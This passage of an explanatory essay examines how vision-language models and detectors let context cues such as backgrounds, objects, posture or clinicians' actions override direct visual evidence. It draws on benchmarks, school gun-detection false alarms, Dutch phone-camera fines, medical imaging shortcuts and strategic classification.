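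Cho and colleagues also prompted Gemini to reason and then answer in its own words, and they read its explanations. On misleading backgrounds, they attributed 24% of its answers to the setting. For example, when the character mimed climbing in a concert hall, Gemini answered that someone was conducting an orchestra. The researchers had instructed it to think only about the action and warned that relevant backgrounds and objects might be missing.

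Of the answers that were wrong on a blank background, 43% became right on a fitting one. For a mimed dart throw, Gemini described the character holding and releasing an imaginary dart. We can't tell from the explanation whether it saw the throw more clearly or inferred the dart from the background and described the movement to match.

On blank backgrounds, about 70% of Gemini's descriptions of the movement were partly or completely wrong. When a model identifies the movement this poorly, relying on the setting is sensible by Bayes' rule. It also works well on ordinary videos, since the same models were almost perfect on 47 live-action clips with the usual objects and scenery.

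When GPT-4o Mini chose from four options, giving it three solved examples raised its score on blank backgrounds from 42% to 74%, but also widened the gap between fitting and misleading backgrounds from 29 to 42 points. The examples did not improve its score on blank backgrounds when it answered in its own words. They therefore seem to have helped it choose between the options more than recognise the movement.

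All six models date from early 2025 or before, so the results don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 recognise mimes.

### Unusual places and empty scenes

In *MASH-VLM*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) used real videos to test whether models infer actions from settings and settings from actions. Their benchmark, UNSCENE, has 719 videos of actions in unusual places and 601 of scenes without people. One video shows a person kicking a ball on a basketball court. They asked GPT-4-turbo, without showing it the video, which actions are likely on a basketball court and where people are likely to kick a ball. It suggested actions such as dunking and places such as a soccer field.

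The model under test then had to say "yes" to the true description and "no" to a likely but false one. Saying that the person is dunking would count as an error about the action caused by the setting, and saying that the scene is a soccer field would count as an error about the setting caused by the action. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly.

| Model | Actions in unusual places | Settings of unusual actions | Actions in empty scenes |
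|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | 5.8% | 6.0% | 15.3% |
| VideoChat | 22.1% | 24.2% | 33.6% |
| Chat-UniVi | 22.5% | 23.4% | 6.7% |
| VideoChat2 | 42.0% | 51.0% | 30.8% |
| ST-LLM | 44.4% | 36.3% | 24.8% |
| MASH-VLM | 38.4% | 80.3% | 54.9% |

Tossing a coin for each answer would give 25%, and always saying "yes" would give zero. Video-ChatGPT's scores of about 6% therefore don't show that it followed the context, since it may have said "yes" to almost everything.

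Whether settings or actions were harder depended on the model. VideoChat2 did better on settings, while ST-LLM did better on actions. MASH-VLM, which Bae and colleagues designed to separate information about movement from information about appearance, did far better than the other models on settings but worse than VideoChat2 and ST-LLM on actions. UNSCENE does not include the same actions in their usual places, so some errors may come from actions that a model would fail to recognise anywhere.

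The empty scenes contain no movement to misread, yet models reported skiing or snowboarding when shown a snowy mountain with nobody on it. A tendency to say "yes" could again explain some of the low scores, but it would not affect the open-ended descriptions that Bae and colleagues also asked for. GPT-3.5 scored these descriptions from 0 to 5 against the true labels. The five older models averaged between 1.7 and 2.9 on the empty scenes, which suggests that they often described actions that were not there.

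### Objects and earlier movements as clues

In *MoHallBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested separately how objects and settings affect the actions that models report. For this part of their benchmark, they used videos of everyday activities at home and counted how often each action occurred with each object and in each kind of room. They then took clips in which a person did something unusual with an object and asked models about a more usual action that did not occur. They did the same for rooms.

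Chen and colleagues asked each question in two forms, one asking whether the video shows the action and the other whether it shows nobody doing it. A model that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" therefore gets exactly half of the questions right.

Chen and colleagues tested ten open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the models were right 81% of the time about the unusual actions that people performed with objects. For actions that were absent, they were right only 38% of the time when the object suggested the action, compared with 53% when the room suggested it. Answering "yes" to every question would score 50%, so a preference for "yes" can't explain the 38%. The models tended to report the object's usual action regardless of the question's wording.

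All ten models did worse with objects than with rooms, but objects were also much stronger clues in the questions that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail. There, an object predicted its usual action with a probability of up to 0.97, compared with a maximum of about 0.06 for a room. The worse results with objects therefore don't mean that the models give objects more weight than the evidence justifies.

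For Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on absent actions fell from 57% to 23% as the link between the object and the action became stronger. Chen and colleagues then separated actions that are typical of a particular object from those that are common with everything, using *pointwise mutual information*:

$$\text{PMI}(o,v) = \log \frac{P(v \mid o)}{P(v)}$$

Here o is the object and v is the verb. The value is zero if the verb is as common with this object as it is in general, and positive if it is more common. "Drink" would have a high value for a cup, while "hold" would have a low one because people hold almost everything.

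Among absent actions whose verbs often go with the object, Qwen3-VL-8B was right about 67% of those most specific to the object, but only 22% of the middle group and 30% of the least specific. The ratio in Bayes' formula measures how much the object raises the probability of the verb. If that ratio were causing the errors, the model should have made more errors on the most specific verbs. Many of the errors may instead come from a high prior for common actions, whatever the object.

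Chen and colleagues suggest that a model needs stronger visual confirmation before it reports an action specific to one object. Common actions may also be harder to rule out. For example, someone drinking from a cup has usually picked it up, perhaps just before the clip began. If the source videos' labels missed some of these brief actions, the benchmark would also count some right answers as wrong.

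An earlier movement can suggest a later one in the same way. Chen and colleagues cut videos of dives before the diver reached the water, then asked whether the video showed the diver entering it. Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly 80% of the time when given the first 10% of the dive, 6% of the time when given half, and almost never when given 70%. A diver in mid-air will reach the water, so the inference is sound, but the question was about what the video showed. When the ten models gave open-ended descriptions of cut-off videos of dives and similar activities, between 6% and 67% of their descriptions included the missing ending.

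A preference for an object's usual action may also affect systems that detect interactions between people and objects. In *A Study of Failure Modes in Two-Stage Human-Object Interaction Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) examined four detectors on pictures of horses, balls, skateboards and bicycles. For each object, the detectors tended to do better on the verbs that went with it most often in training. For example, all four recognised kicking a ball well, even though it was not especially common in the training set as a whole. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because kicking makes up a large share of what people do with balls.

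This is a correlation across four kinds of object, and extra examples of riding may just teach a detector to recognise riding better. Bansal and colleagues' experiment with horse pictures is stronger evidence, because when they changed the training pictures, the link between horses and riding changed too.

Some engineers try to prevent this kind of error. *Egocentric Action Recognition with Objects and Vision-Language Affordances* (2026) describes a system that decides whether a person is using an object. The system first makes a vision-language model describe where the hands are, so that the model does not base its answer on the object alone.

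### Who is doing what to whom

A model may recognise the participants and the action but swap the participants' roles. Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing vs. Believing*, generated 400 pictures of reversed roles for a benchmark called CAIT. In one, a rabbit chases a tiger, and in another, a bear cub bottle-feeds a zookeeper. The model chooses between two descriptions that differ only in who does what to whom. This is closest to a test of how object cues affect judgments of action, because the participants' identities suggest who is chasing or feeding.

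The table shows the percentage of correct answers when models answered immediately and, for small open models, when they reasoned first. For the last column, each model described the picture in its own words, and leading models then chose between the two options using only that description.

| | Answering at once | Reasoning first | Judged from its description |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.8 | not tested | not tested |
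| Grok 4.3 | 89.3 | not tested | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5 | not tested | 83.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.3 | not tested | 78.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5 | not tested | 77.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 47.5 | 45.8 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.0 | 64.3 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 37.5 | 49.8 | 60.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.0 | 53.5 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 32.8 | 60.3 | 70.7 |

The five people who took the test averaged less than four seconds per picture. The four leading models scored 6 to 14 points below them. Most of the small open models did clearly worse than the 50% expected by chance with two options, although Ling and colleagues describe them as performing at chance. A model that guessed on 400 questions would almost never score as low as 33%.

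A model scores below chance when it chooses the wrong answer more often than the right one. On CAIT the wrong answer is always the usual one, so a score of 33% means the model chose the usual description two times out of three. It could do this without the picture, because the sentences alone are enough to tell that tigers chasing rabbits is the more usual event. A model that relied only on which event is more usual would score close to zero.

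LLaVA-NeXT seems to have a different problem. Its F1 score was 0.35, well below its accuracy, which suggests that it chose the same letter almost every time. Doing so gives about 50% accuracy whatever the pictures show.

The models' descriptions help show whether the evidence was available to them. Qwen3-VL-4B chose the right roles 33% of the time, but the judges chose correctly from its descriptions 71% of the time. If the judges could only guess when a description was unclear, at least 41% of the descriptions must have conveyed the right roles. So the model could often describe what was happening, but chose the usual description when it had to pick one. This is stronger evidence of an override than the low score alone. Ling and colleagues emphasise that small models also "corrected" unusual roles in their descriptions, which may explain many of the judges' errors.

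Reasoning before answering helped most of the eight small models that Ling and colleagues tested, but it mainly brought them up to about 50%. Only the two Qwen3-VL models clearly exceeded that level. For the others, reasoning seems to have weakened the preference for the usual answer without helping them work out the roles. Answers also took longer, and Qwen3-VL-8B's average time per question rose from 0.9 to 7.7 seconds. Six open models trained to reason before answering scored between 55% and 68%.

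Some models gave wrong answers after reasoning. Gemma 3 12B rejected the description of a toy mouse swatting a cat as physically impossible. InternVL 3.5 correctly concluded that a girl was guiding her father on his bicycle, but then gave the letter of the other option. Both kinds of error became more common when models reasoned.

CAIT has no matching pictures with the usual roles, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses when the roles are reversed. The model can also infer from the answer options that an unusual event is possible. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) describes a larger benchmark of 4,500 questions about pictures of rare but real situations, and its rules exclude questions whose wording hints at anything odd.

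### Does the action change what the model calls the object?

A direct test of whether an action affects how a model identifies an object would keep the object the same and change what a person does with it. For example, researchers could show a model someone holding a banana to the ear like a phone and ask what the object is. None of the experiments in this section does this, and such tests appear to be rare.

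Some of the errors in MIME come close to answering this question. When the character mimed drinking from a cup, Gemini described a hand at the ear and reported a phone call. But it had misread the movement, so the error doesn't show what it would do with a posture it recognised. The hand was also empty, and the question asked what the character was pretending to do. *Human Behavior Atlas* (2025) reproduces a marking rule from *MimeQA*, another test with mimes, that accepts invisible objects if they are relevant to the question. A model can therefore be right to name a phone in a mime's empty hand, even though the same answer could be wrong for a driver.

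*Failure Modes of Vision-Language Models for Human Activity Understanding in Thermal HRI* (2026) reports that models given thermal video mistook brushing teeth for drinking. Both actions bring a hand to the mouth, and a thermal camera may show little of the toothbrush. The error is consistent with models relying on movement when the object is hard to see. But the models had to name the action, so they may have confused the movements without making any judgment about the object.

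The best evidence comes from a handgun detector that Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues built. It raised more false alarms when it also used the person's pose. Pose can therefore change a model's judgment about what is in a hand. However, they designed the detector to use pose, so the result doesn't show how strongly a general vision-language model relies on it.

A swap test for such models would need at least four pictures, showing a banana and a phone each held at the ear and in front of the chest. If the model calls the banana a phone only at the ear, the posture has overridden the object evidence. The phone pictures would show whether the model also misses real phones away from the ear, and whether the posture makes it worse at telling the objects apart or only more likely to answer "phone". The hand would have to cover the same amount of the object in both positions. Otherwise, the model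 might fail to recognise the banana at the ear because the fingers hide more of it.

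## What has happened when such systems were used in schools, on roads and in hospitals?

Some schools in the United States use software that searches security-camera footage for guns, and Dutch police use cameras that search for phones in drivers' hands. Both have falsely reported a gun or phone when a person's posture suggested one, but no published test shows that the posture caused any of these reports. Medical researchers have come much closer to isolating the cue, because they could run the software themselves or had the records of thousands of patients.

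### A clarinet in Florida

On 9 December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after an alert from ZeroEyes, a company whose software scans camera footage for weapons. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) quotes the police report, which describes a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon "in the position of a shouldered rifle". An officer searched classrooms and found nobody. Dispatchers then said that, on closer review of the image, the rifle might be a band instrument.

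The officer found a student with a clarinet in the band room. It was a Christmas dress-up day, and the student had come as a military character from the film *Red One*. According to WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County*, he was also wearing a tactical vest. He said he was not aware of holding the clarinet in a way that could trigger an alert.

ZeroEyes says that trained employees review every alert before it goes out, so at least one person failed to catch the mistake. Sam Alaimo, a co-founder, told The Washington Post that neither the company nor the school thought ZeroEyes had made an error, and that it was better to send the police than not to. The superintendent told a parent that the system had worked as intended. In a letter, the principal asked families to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, although the student said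 he hadn't meant to pretend.

Alaimo's defence concerns the decision to call the police, which can be reasonable even if the object turns out to be a clarinet. Let p be the probability of a gun, M the cost of ignoring a real one and F the cost of sending police for nothing. Sending them is the better choice when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{F}{M}$$

If ignoring a real gun is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, sending police makes sense whenever the probability of a gun is above about 0.1%. At that threshold, almost every alert would be false.

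A person's posture can then determine the decision even when a gun remains very unlikely. Suppose a camera shows someone in a school with a long dark object, and the odds that it is a rifle are one to a million. Suppose also that a shooting stance is 1,000 times as common among people with rifles as among people without. If the person is in that stance, the odds rise to one to a thousand, which is just enough to justify sending the police.

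Camouflage and a tactical vest are unusual in a school corridor on most days, but not when students dress up as film characters. A reviewer who didn't know about the dress-up day would have given the costume too much weight.

The harm from a false alarm, F, is also hard to estimate. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network told The Washington Post that false reports can cause "alarm fatigue", in which people stop taking alerts seriously, and can lead to dangerous encounters with armed police. If each false alarm makes the next alert less effective, F is larger than the disruption caused by one lockdown.

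The software flagged a clarinet that a student in military dress was holding like a rifle, and human review did not stop the alert. The posture probably influenced the reviewers, since Alaimo defended their decision by saying that the student strongly resembled "a shooter about to do something bad". There is less evidence that it influenced the software. A clarinet is a long dark tube, and holding it at the shoulder shows a camera its full length, so the object itself may have looked like a gun barrel. Some research detectors, such as the handgun detector by Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues, use body pose, but ZeroEyes and Omnilert are not known to do so.

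The school district has worked with ZeroEyes since 2021, and students presumably often carry clarinets past cameras. No earlier clarinet seems to have caused a lockdown, which is weak evidence that the posture or the costume mattered. But the software might have flagged clarinets before and reviewers might have rejected the alerts. To test whether posture or costume mattered, someone would have to film the same student carrying the clarinet by his side and at his shoulder, in ordinary clothes and in costume, and compare the scores the software gave before human review.

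### A crisp bag in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Gun-detection software from Omnilert flagged something he was holding. About twenty minutes later, police arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon, and the object was apparently an empty bag of Doritos.

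Tsui and Sottile, in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, quote Allen as saying he held the bag with "two hands and one finger out". If so, he may have looked as if he were holding a pistol. He also said that police found the bag on the floor near where he had been standing. The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet, reported instead that he had put the bag in his pocket and that police found only the bag. WMAR-2 News' *I don't think a chip bag should be mistaken for a gun* reports that he crumpled the bag into his pocket and that officers later found it by the door.

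These accounts may describe different moments. The bag could have been in his hand when the camera recorded it, in his pocket soon afterwards and on the ground when the police searched. The accounts matter because a flat, open bag provides very different evidence about the object from a crumpled one mostly hidden by a hand.

The explanations for the alert also differ. An Omnilert spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it had all contributed, and that the image still looked like a gun to most people. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) says that all the system's alerts are "based on objects, not individuals".

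Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the incident and issued a report in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector general attributed the perceived threat to the movement of Allen's hand, "including its position and angle", and said the software had not treated a blue crisp bag by itself as a threat. The report described an unidentified item near his hip or pocket that extended slightly beyond his fingers at an angle. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), it also mentioned the item's reflective properties.

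This is the closest any official account comes to attributing a false alert to an action cue. But a hand's position also determines how much of an object appears on camera. Fingers closed around a shiny bag could leave only a small, angled piece visible, and a detector might report a gun from the shape of that piece alone. If the software judges each frame separately, it can use the hand's position but not its movement.

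Researchers could tell these explanations apart with a swap test, either painting the item out of the image or placing the same visible piece of bag in a hand hanging loosely at Allen's side. The Baltimore Banner's account of the inspector general's findings mentions no such test, and Omnilert declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy.

People who saw the image disagreed about what it showed. Omnilert's reviewers accepted that it might be a gun, while the school district's safety staff rejected this within two minutes. Allen said it looked like a bag of crisps. In WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, several officers also decided that it looked more like a bag, but by then they had searched Allen and found no gun.

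### How the cancelled alert led to a search

The district's timeline starts with the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

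The principal had opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the picture. The inspector general found that zooming in on the hand could make a user miss the text saying that staff had cancelled the alert. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. Under the district's rules, only the safety staff were supposed to decide whether to call the police, and everyone else received alerts just for their information.

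The officers received a description in words rather than the image, and the cancellation did not reach them. The report of a person with a weapon was itself context, and it made them think a gun was likely before they saw Allen.

According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of what the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the district over two years required police. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 initial flags would reach the district, and fewer than 4 would need police. The students' lawyers call over 99% of alerts false positives, but Matthews points out that some involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look.

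The lawyers also say the alert gave a 90% probability of a gun. If the other forwarded alerts had similar scores, about 360 of those 400 should have shown guns, which is hard to reconcile with fewer than 4 needing the police. The other alerts' scores aren't public, so this one may have been unusually high.

A detector's score can also be too high because guns were more common in its training data than they are where it is used. Suppose half the pictures a detector learned from show guns. A score of 90% then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. If only one in 10,000 of the people it examines at a school has a gun, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.09%. We don't know what proportion of Omnilert's training pictures showed guns, but any detector trained mostly on pictures of guns and used in ordinary schools needs this kind of correction.

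### Bias, liability and missed guns

Allen is Black, and his grandfather asked whether racial bias had contributed to the alert. The inspector general concluded that the software showed no bias, because it does not consider race or gender and only analyses a moving object. That reasoning is incomplete, because a detector that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about some groups, for example if the contrast between a hand and an object affects its score. Testing this would require comparing false alerts for people with different skin tones who hold the same objects in the same light.

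His grandfather also questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students. In Payne's experiments, people who had to answer quickly mistook tools for guns more often after seeing a Black face. These results make the question reasonable, but they don't show what this principal would have done.

On 17 November 2026, Allen and the three friends with him sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials. *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026) alleges that staff at Omnilert, the school and the police missed or ignored clear evidence that there was no gun. According to the Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert*, the complaint also alleges that the principal forwarded a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active.

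The students want damages and a court order barring the county from using such software until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. The court has not yet ruled on any of these claims. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) states that the software "had read Allen's hand movements", but this adds no independent evidence about how the software works.

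Omnilert apologised to the students after they sued. WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company after bag of chips* (2026) reports that the company also defended sending anything that could be a gun to human reviewers, on the grounds that missing a real gun is the worst outcome. A second lawsuit accuses Omnilert of missing a real gun. Its software did not detect the handgun of a student who killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. The Washington Post, citing CNN, reports that he was too far from the cameras. Lowering the threshold for an alert may not help when a gun takes up only a few pixels, and it would produce more false alarms at every other school.

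### A scratched head and an ice pack

Dutch police use a system called MONOcam to look for drivers holding phones. According to the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the software finds a car's number plate, then its windscreen, and examines only the driver's side. It looks for hands, mobile electronic devices and phone holders. If it finds a device in a hand and not in a holder, it saves the photographs as a possible offence. An employee then reviews the photographs and deletes those that don't show an offence.

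Tim Hanssen, the driver who says he was fined for scratching his head, was on the A2 motorway near Weert in the autumn of 2023. The AI Incident Database treats the camera's detection of a phone as false and lists the camera's developer as unknown, although one of the news reports it collects identifies the system as MONOcam. We know that Hanssen received the fine and denies having held a phone. The evidence that his hand was empty is mainly his own account, and the claim that its position caused the error is a further inference.

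In the second case, the driver was holding an ice pack. PetaPixel's *Dutch Woman Fined $500 After Traffic Camera Mistakes Ice Pack for Phone* reports that a woman called Floortje was fined 439 euros after driving home from the dentist with the pack against her cheek. She says the photograph shows her phone in its holder in front of her, and that the ice pack is much bigger than a phone. She planned to contest the fine.

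A driver holding an ice pack to the cheek has a phone-like posture and an object that could look like a phone at low resolution. If Hanssen's account is right, his picture had the posture but not the object, so his case would be better evidence that posture matters. We don't have the software's score for a picture of either driver with the hand somewhere else.

It is unclear from the register's description whether the software relies on posture to detect phones. The description lists a hand and a device as separate things to find and does not mention posture. But the part of the software that recognises devices could still have learned to rely on a hand at the ear if its training pictures often showed phones there.

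If the police followed their procedure, an employee approved both fines. A second check is most useful when its mistakes are independent of those of the first. In an invented example, 10,000 drivers pass with an empty hand at the ear, the software wrongly flags 100 of them, and an employee shown all 10,000 pictures would wrongly approve 5%. If their mistakes were unrelated, 5 drivers would receive fines. But if the same postures and shadows misled both the software and the employee, the employee might approve half of the flagged pictures, and 50 drivers would receive fines.

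Reviewers may also trust the software too much. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Washington Post that a reviewer who hears that a computer has found a gun, and that seconds may matter, will tend to call the object a weapon. A Dutch employee checking photographs for a fine has more time. In Payne's later experiment, people could usually correct their mistakes when they had time to answer again, so a slower review should catch more errors if the picture is clear enough.

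We can't estimate from these two cases how often the cameras make mistakes, because drivers who really held a phone rarely go to the newspapers, and some drivers may pay a mistaken fine without complaint.

### Surgical ink and melanoma

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. The ink is an action cue that shows a doctor was worried enough to mark the skin, but it is not a property of the mole. Julia Winkler and colleagues tested whether such marks affected a network already approved for medical use in Europe (*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, 2019).

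A neural network scored close-up pictures of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, a dangerous kind of skin cancer, for the probability of melanoma. In a swap test, it judged each lesion in three versions: without ink, with ink beside it, and cropped so that little besides the lesion remained.

The table converts their percentages into numbers of lesions. The last column gives the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless mole. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

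| Pictures | Melanomas detected, out of 23 | Harmless moles flagged, out of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. It also helped the network detect one more melanoma, as we would expect if it raised the scores of all kinds of lesion. The AUC fell by much less than the false alarms rose, so the network could still rank most melanomas above most moles. The ink therefore did most of its harm by making the network more likely to answer "melanoma", and less by making it worse at telling melanomas from moles.

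Cropping reduced false alarms below the rate for pictures without ink, so ink can't have been the only thing around the moles that caused them. Cropping also makes the mole fill more of the picture, which may itself have reduced false alarms.

Winkler and colleagues suggested that the network had learned the association from its training pictures, where ink might have been more common beside melanomas. Such collections can also contain other diagnostic clues outside the lesion. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Alceu Bissoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks on pictures with the lesions blacked out, and the networks still distinguished melanomas from harmless moles better than chance.

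A doctor's suspicion is evidence, so a network that used doctors' ink marks might be more accurate in a clinic where they mark mostly dangerous moles. But doctors usually consult the software for a second opinion. If the network raises its score because a doctor marked the mole, the increase reflects the doctor's own suspicion but looks like independent confirmation. Multiplying the doctor's likelihood ratio by the network's would then count the same evidence twice.

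### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A collapsed lung (*pneumothorax*) occurs when air leaks into the space around the lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. If an X-ray shows a drain, someone has already made a diagnosis.

Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a network trained on a large public collection of chest X-rays. The labels recorded whether a patient had a collapsed lung but not whether they had a drain, so a radiologist reviewed the positive test cases and recorded which had drains. The network's AUC was 0.87 for all collapsed lungs, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

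Doctors most need to find untreated collapsed lungs, because these patients may still be in danger. The network is weak on these cases, but its overall score doesn't reflect this because most of the positive cases had drains.

The comparison is weaker evidence of cause than Winkler's, because the patients with drains were different people from those without, and their collapsed lungs might have differed in size or visibility. However, a drain removes air, which should often make the remaining collapse smaller and harder to see. The higher score for treated patients is therefore hard to explain unless the network used the drain or something else that goes with treatment.

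Fernando Pérez-García, Sam Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) came closer to a swap test in *RadEdit*. They used an image generator to remove the signs of a collapsed lung from X-rays while leaving the chest drain in place. A detector trained on data in which drains and collapsed lungs usually occurred together was much less accurate on the edited X-rays, because it often still detected a collapse. The drain, a sign of what doctors had done, overrode the evidence from the lung itself, although the editing may have left some signs of the original collapse.

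A later study, *Mask of Truth* (2025) by Théo Sourget and colleagues, found that the problem extends beyond drains. Networks trained on a large Spanish collection of chest X-rays still scored better than chance when the clinically relevant region was hidden. Those trained on complete X-rays even did better with that region hidden than with it as the only part visible. This shows that the networks relied on context, but it doesn't identify a single cue, because tubes, scanner settings and the patient's position could all contribute.

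### When doctors order a test

Medical records contain action cues even without pictures. The result of a blood test is direct evidence about the patient's body, but the time of the test depends partly on what doctors and nurses were doing. A test in the middle of the night may mean that someone was worried about the patient.

Denis Agniel, Isaac Kohane and Griffin Weber (2018), in *Biases in Electronic Health Record Data Due to Processes within the Healthcare System*, compared cues about doctors' behaviour with direct evidence in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the 272 kinds of laboratory test they examined, the mere fact that a doctor had ordered the test was associated with whether the patient survived for three years.

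In a comparison of 174 kinds of test, for 118 of them (68%) the test's timing predicted survival more accurately than its result did. Timing included the hour, the day of the week and the interval between repeated tests.

The timing was still a useful cue for predicting survival in those hospitals because it reflected a doctor's concern, and Bayes' rule would give it weight. Relying on it is risky because its meaning depends on how a hospital works. If a hospital began routine blood tests at 4 a.m. so that results were ready for the morning round, a model trained on the old records could treat healthy patients as if someone had been worried about them. Agniel and colleagues measured how informative the two cues were, but did not test what a model does when they conflict.

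In *Machine Learning for Patient Risk Stratification*, Brett Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) trained models on records of 42.9 million hospital admissions, using only administrative data such as patients' ages and what the hospital charged for on the first day. The models had no test results or vital signs, but they still predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, close to that of published models that used complete medical records. A high score on complete records is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned much about patients' bodies, because their doctors' actions could be enough to produce it.

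The same difficulty affects software that hospitals already use. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Fahad Kamran and colleagues, 2024) examined a model from the medical-records company Epic that is meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, early enough for doctors to act. The model's AUC was 0.87 over patients' entire hospital stays, but it fell to 0.62 when the researchers counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood.

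Part of this drop would occur even in a model that ignored doctors' actions, because patients show fewer physical signs of sepsis early on. To measure the effect of the blood culture order alone, researchers would have to remove it from a patient's record, keep the vital signs and test results the same, and see how far the risk score fell. Whatever causes the drop, the timing matters to doctors, because they already suspect an infection by the time they order a blood culture.

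## Can people change a model's judgment by changing the context?

A driver who wants to avoid a fine can hold the phone in the lap instead of at the ear, which removes the posture that usually goes with phone use. Pictures taken before the cameras arrived would show few drivers doing this to avoid detection, so a model trained on them would overestimate how reliably the posture indicates phone use.

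Suppose again that 95 of every 100 drivers with a phone have a hand at the ear, and 5 of every 100 without one. Then 45 of every 100 drivers with phones hear about the cameras and lower their hands. A hand at the ear is still 10 times as likely with a phone as without one, down from 19 times. But a hand away from the ear, which used to be 19 times as likely without a phone as with one, is now only 1.9 times as likely. If half of all drivers hold phones, the accuracy of a model that follows the posture falls from 95% to 72.5%, below the 80% it could get from the object evidence. A complete reversal of the posture would reduce its accuracy to 0%, but a much smaller change is enough to make the posture less reliable than the object evidence.

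The cue becomes less reliable because the people who change it are those who benefit from changing it. The drivers still flagged are those who haven't heard about the cameras and those who are just scratching an itch.

People other than the person being judged can also change the context. A bystander can put an object or a sign in view of the camera, and a user who supplies the picture and the question can add a caption or word the question so that it implies an answer.

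### What it costs to change a cue

Economists and computer scientists study this problem as *strategic classification*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a person who can change their features from x to x′ and wants to make the following difference as large as possible:

$$u(x') - c(x, x')$$

Here u is the benefit the person gets from the model's response to x′, and c is the cost of the change. Researchers often assume that c grows with the square of the change, so small changes have a low cost and large ones quickly stop being worthwhile. If each unit of a cue raises the person's score by β, and changing the cue by d units has a cost of kd²/2, the best change is β/k. People therefore change a cue more when it has more weight in the model, and less when the cost of changing it is higher.

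If everyone changed a cue by the same amount, the model could subtract that amount and lose nothing. The model does worse when people change the cue by different amounts for reasons it can't observe, such as whether they know about the rule or how easy they find the change. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite earlier theoretical work showing that such differences make behaviour less informative.

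The table compares the costs for the driver, or for someone who wants to change what a model reports about the driver.

| What changes | What it takes | Does the right answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Posture | Moving a hand | No |
| Nearby object | Carrying or placing something cheap | No |
| Caption | Writing a few words | No |
| Appearance of the phone | Covering or disguising it | No |
| Presence of the phone | Giving up the call | Yes |

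Object evidence can also mislead, since a driver can hide a phone in a sleeve. Holding the phone in the lap may remove both the object cue and the posture cue if the camera can't see that far down. But hiding a phone usually takes more effort than changing posture, and the phone has to stay hidden under closer inspection. If the driver puts the phone away altogether, "no phone" becomes the right answer.

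*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) makes a related distinction between features that influence an outcome and features that only predict it. People can improve an outcome by changing a feature that influences it. For example, an exam can lead students to learn more, but a driver who lowers the phone during a call is just as distracted as before.

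Making a cue harder to exploit can also burden honest people. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) measures this burden as the average cost of getting a favourable decision for people who deserve one. Drivers with empty hands would bear this burden if they had to avoid touching their ears, as would schoolchildren if they had to take care how they held a clarinet.

### When people change their own behaviour

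Björkegren and colleagues tested how people respond to such incentives in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built an app that recorded how people used their phones, and paid them according to what it inferred. Some participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed they had a high income, and others if it guessed they were intelligent.

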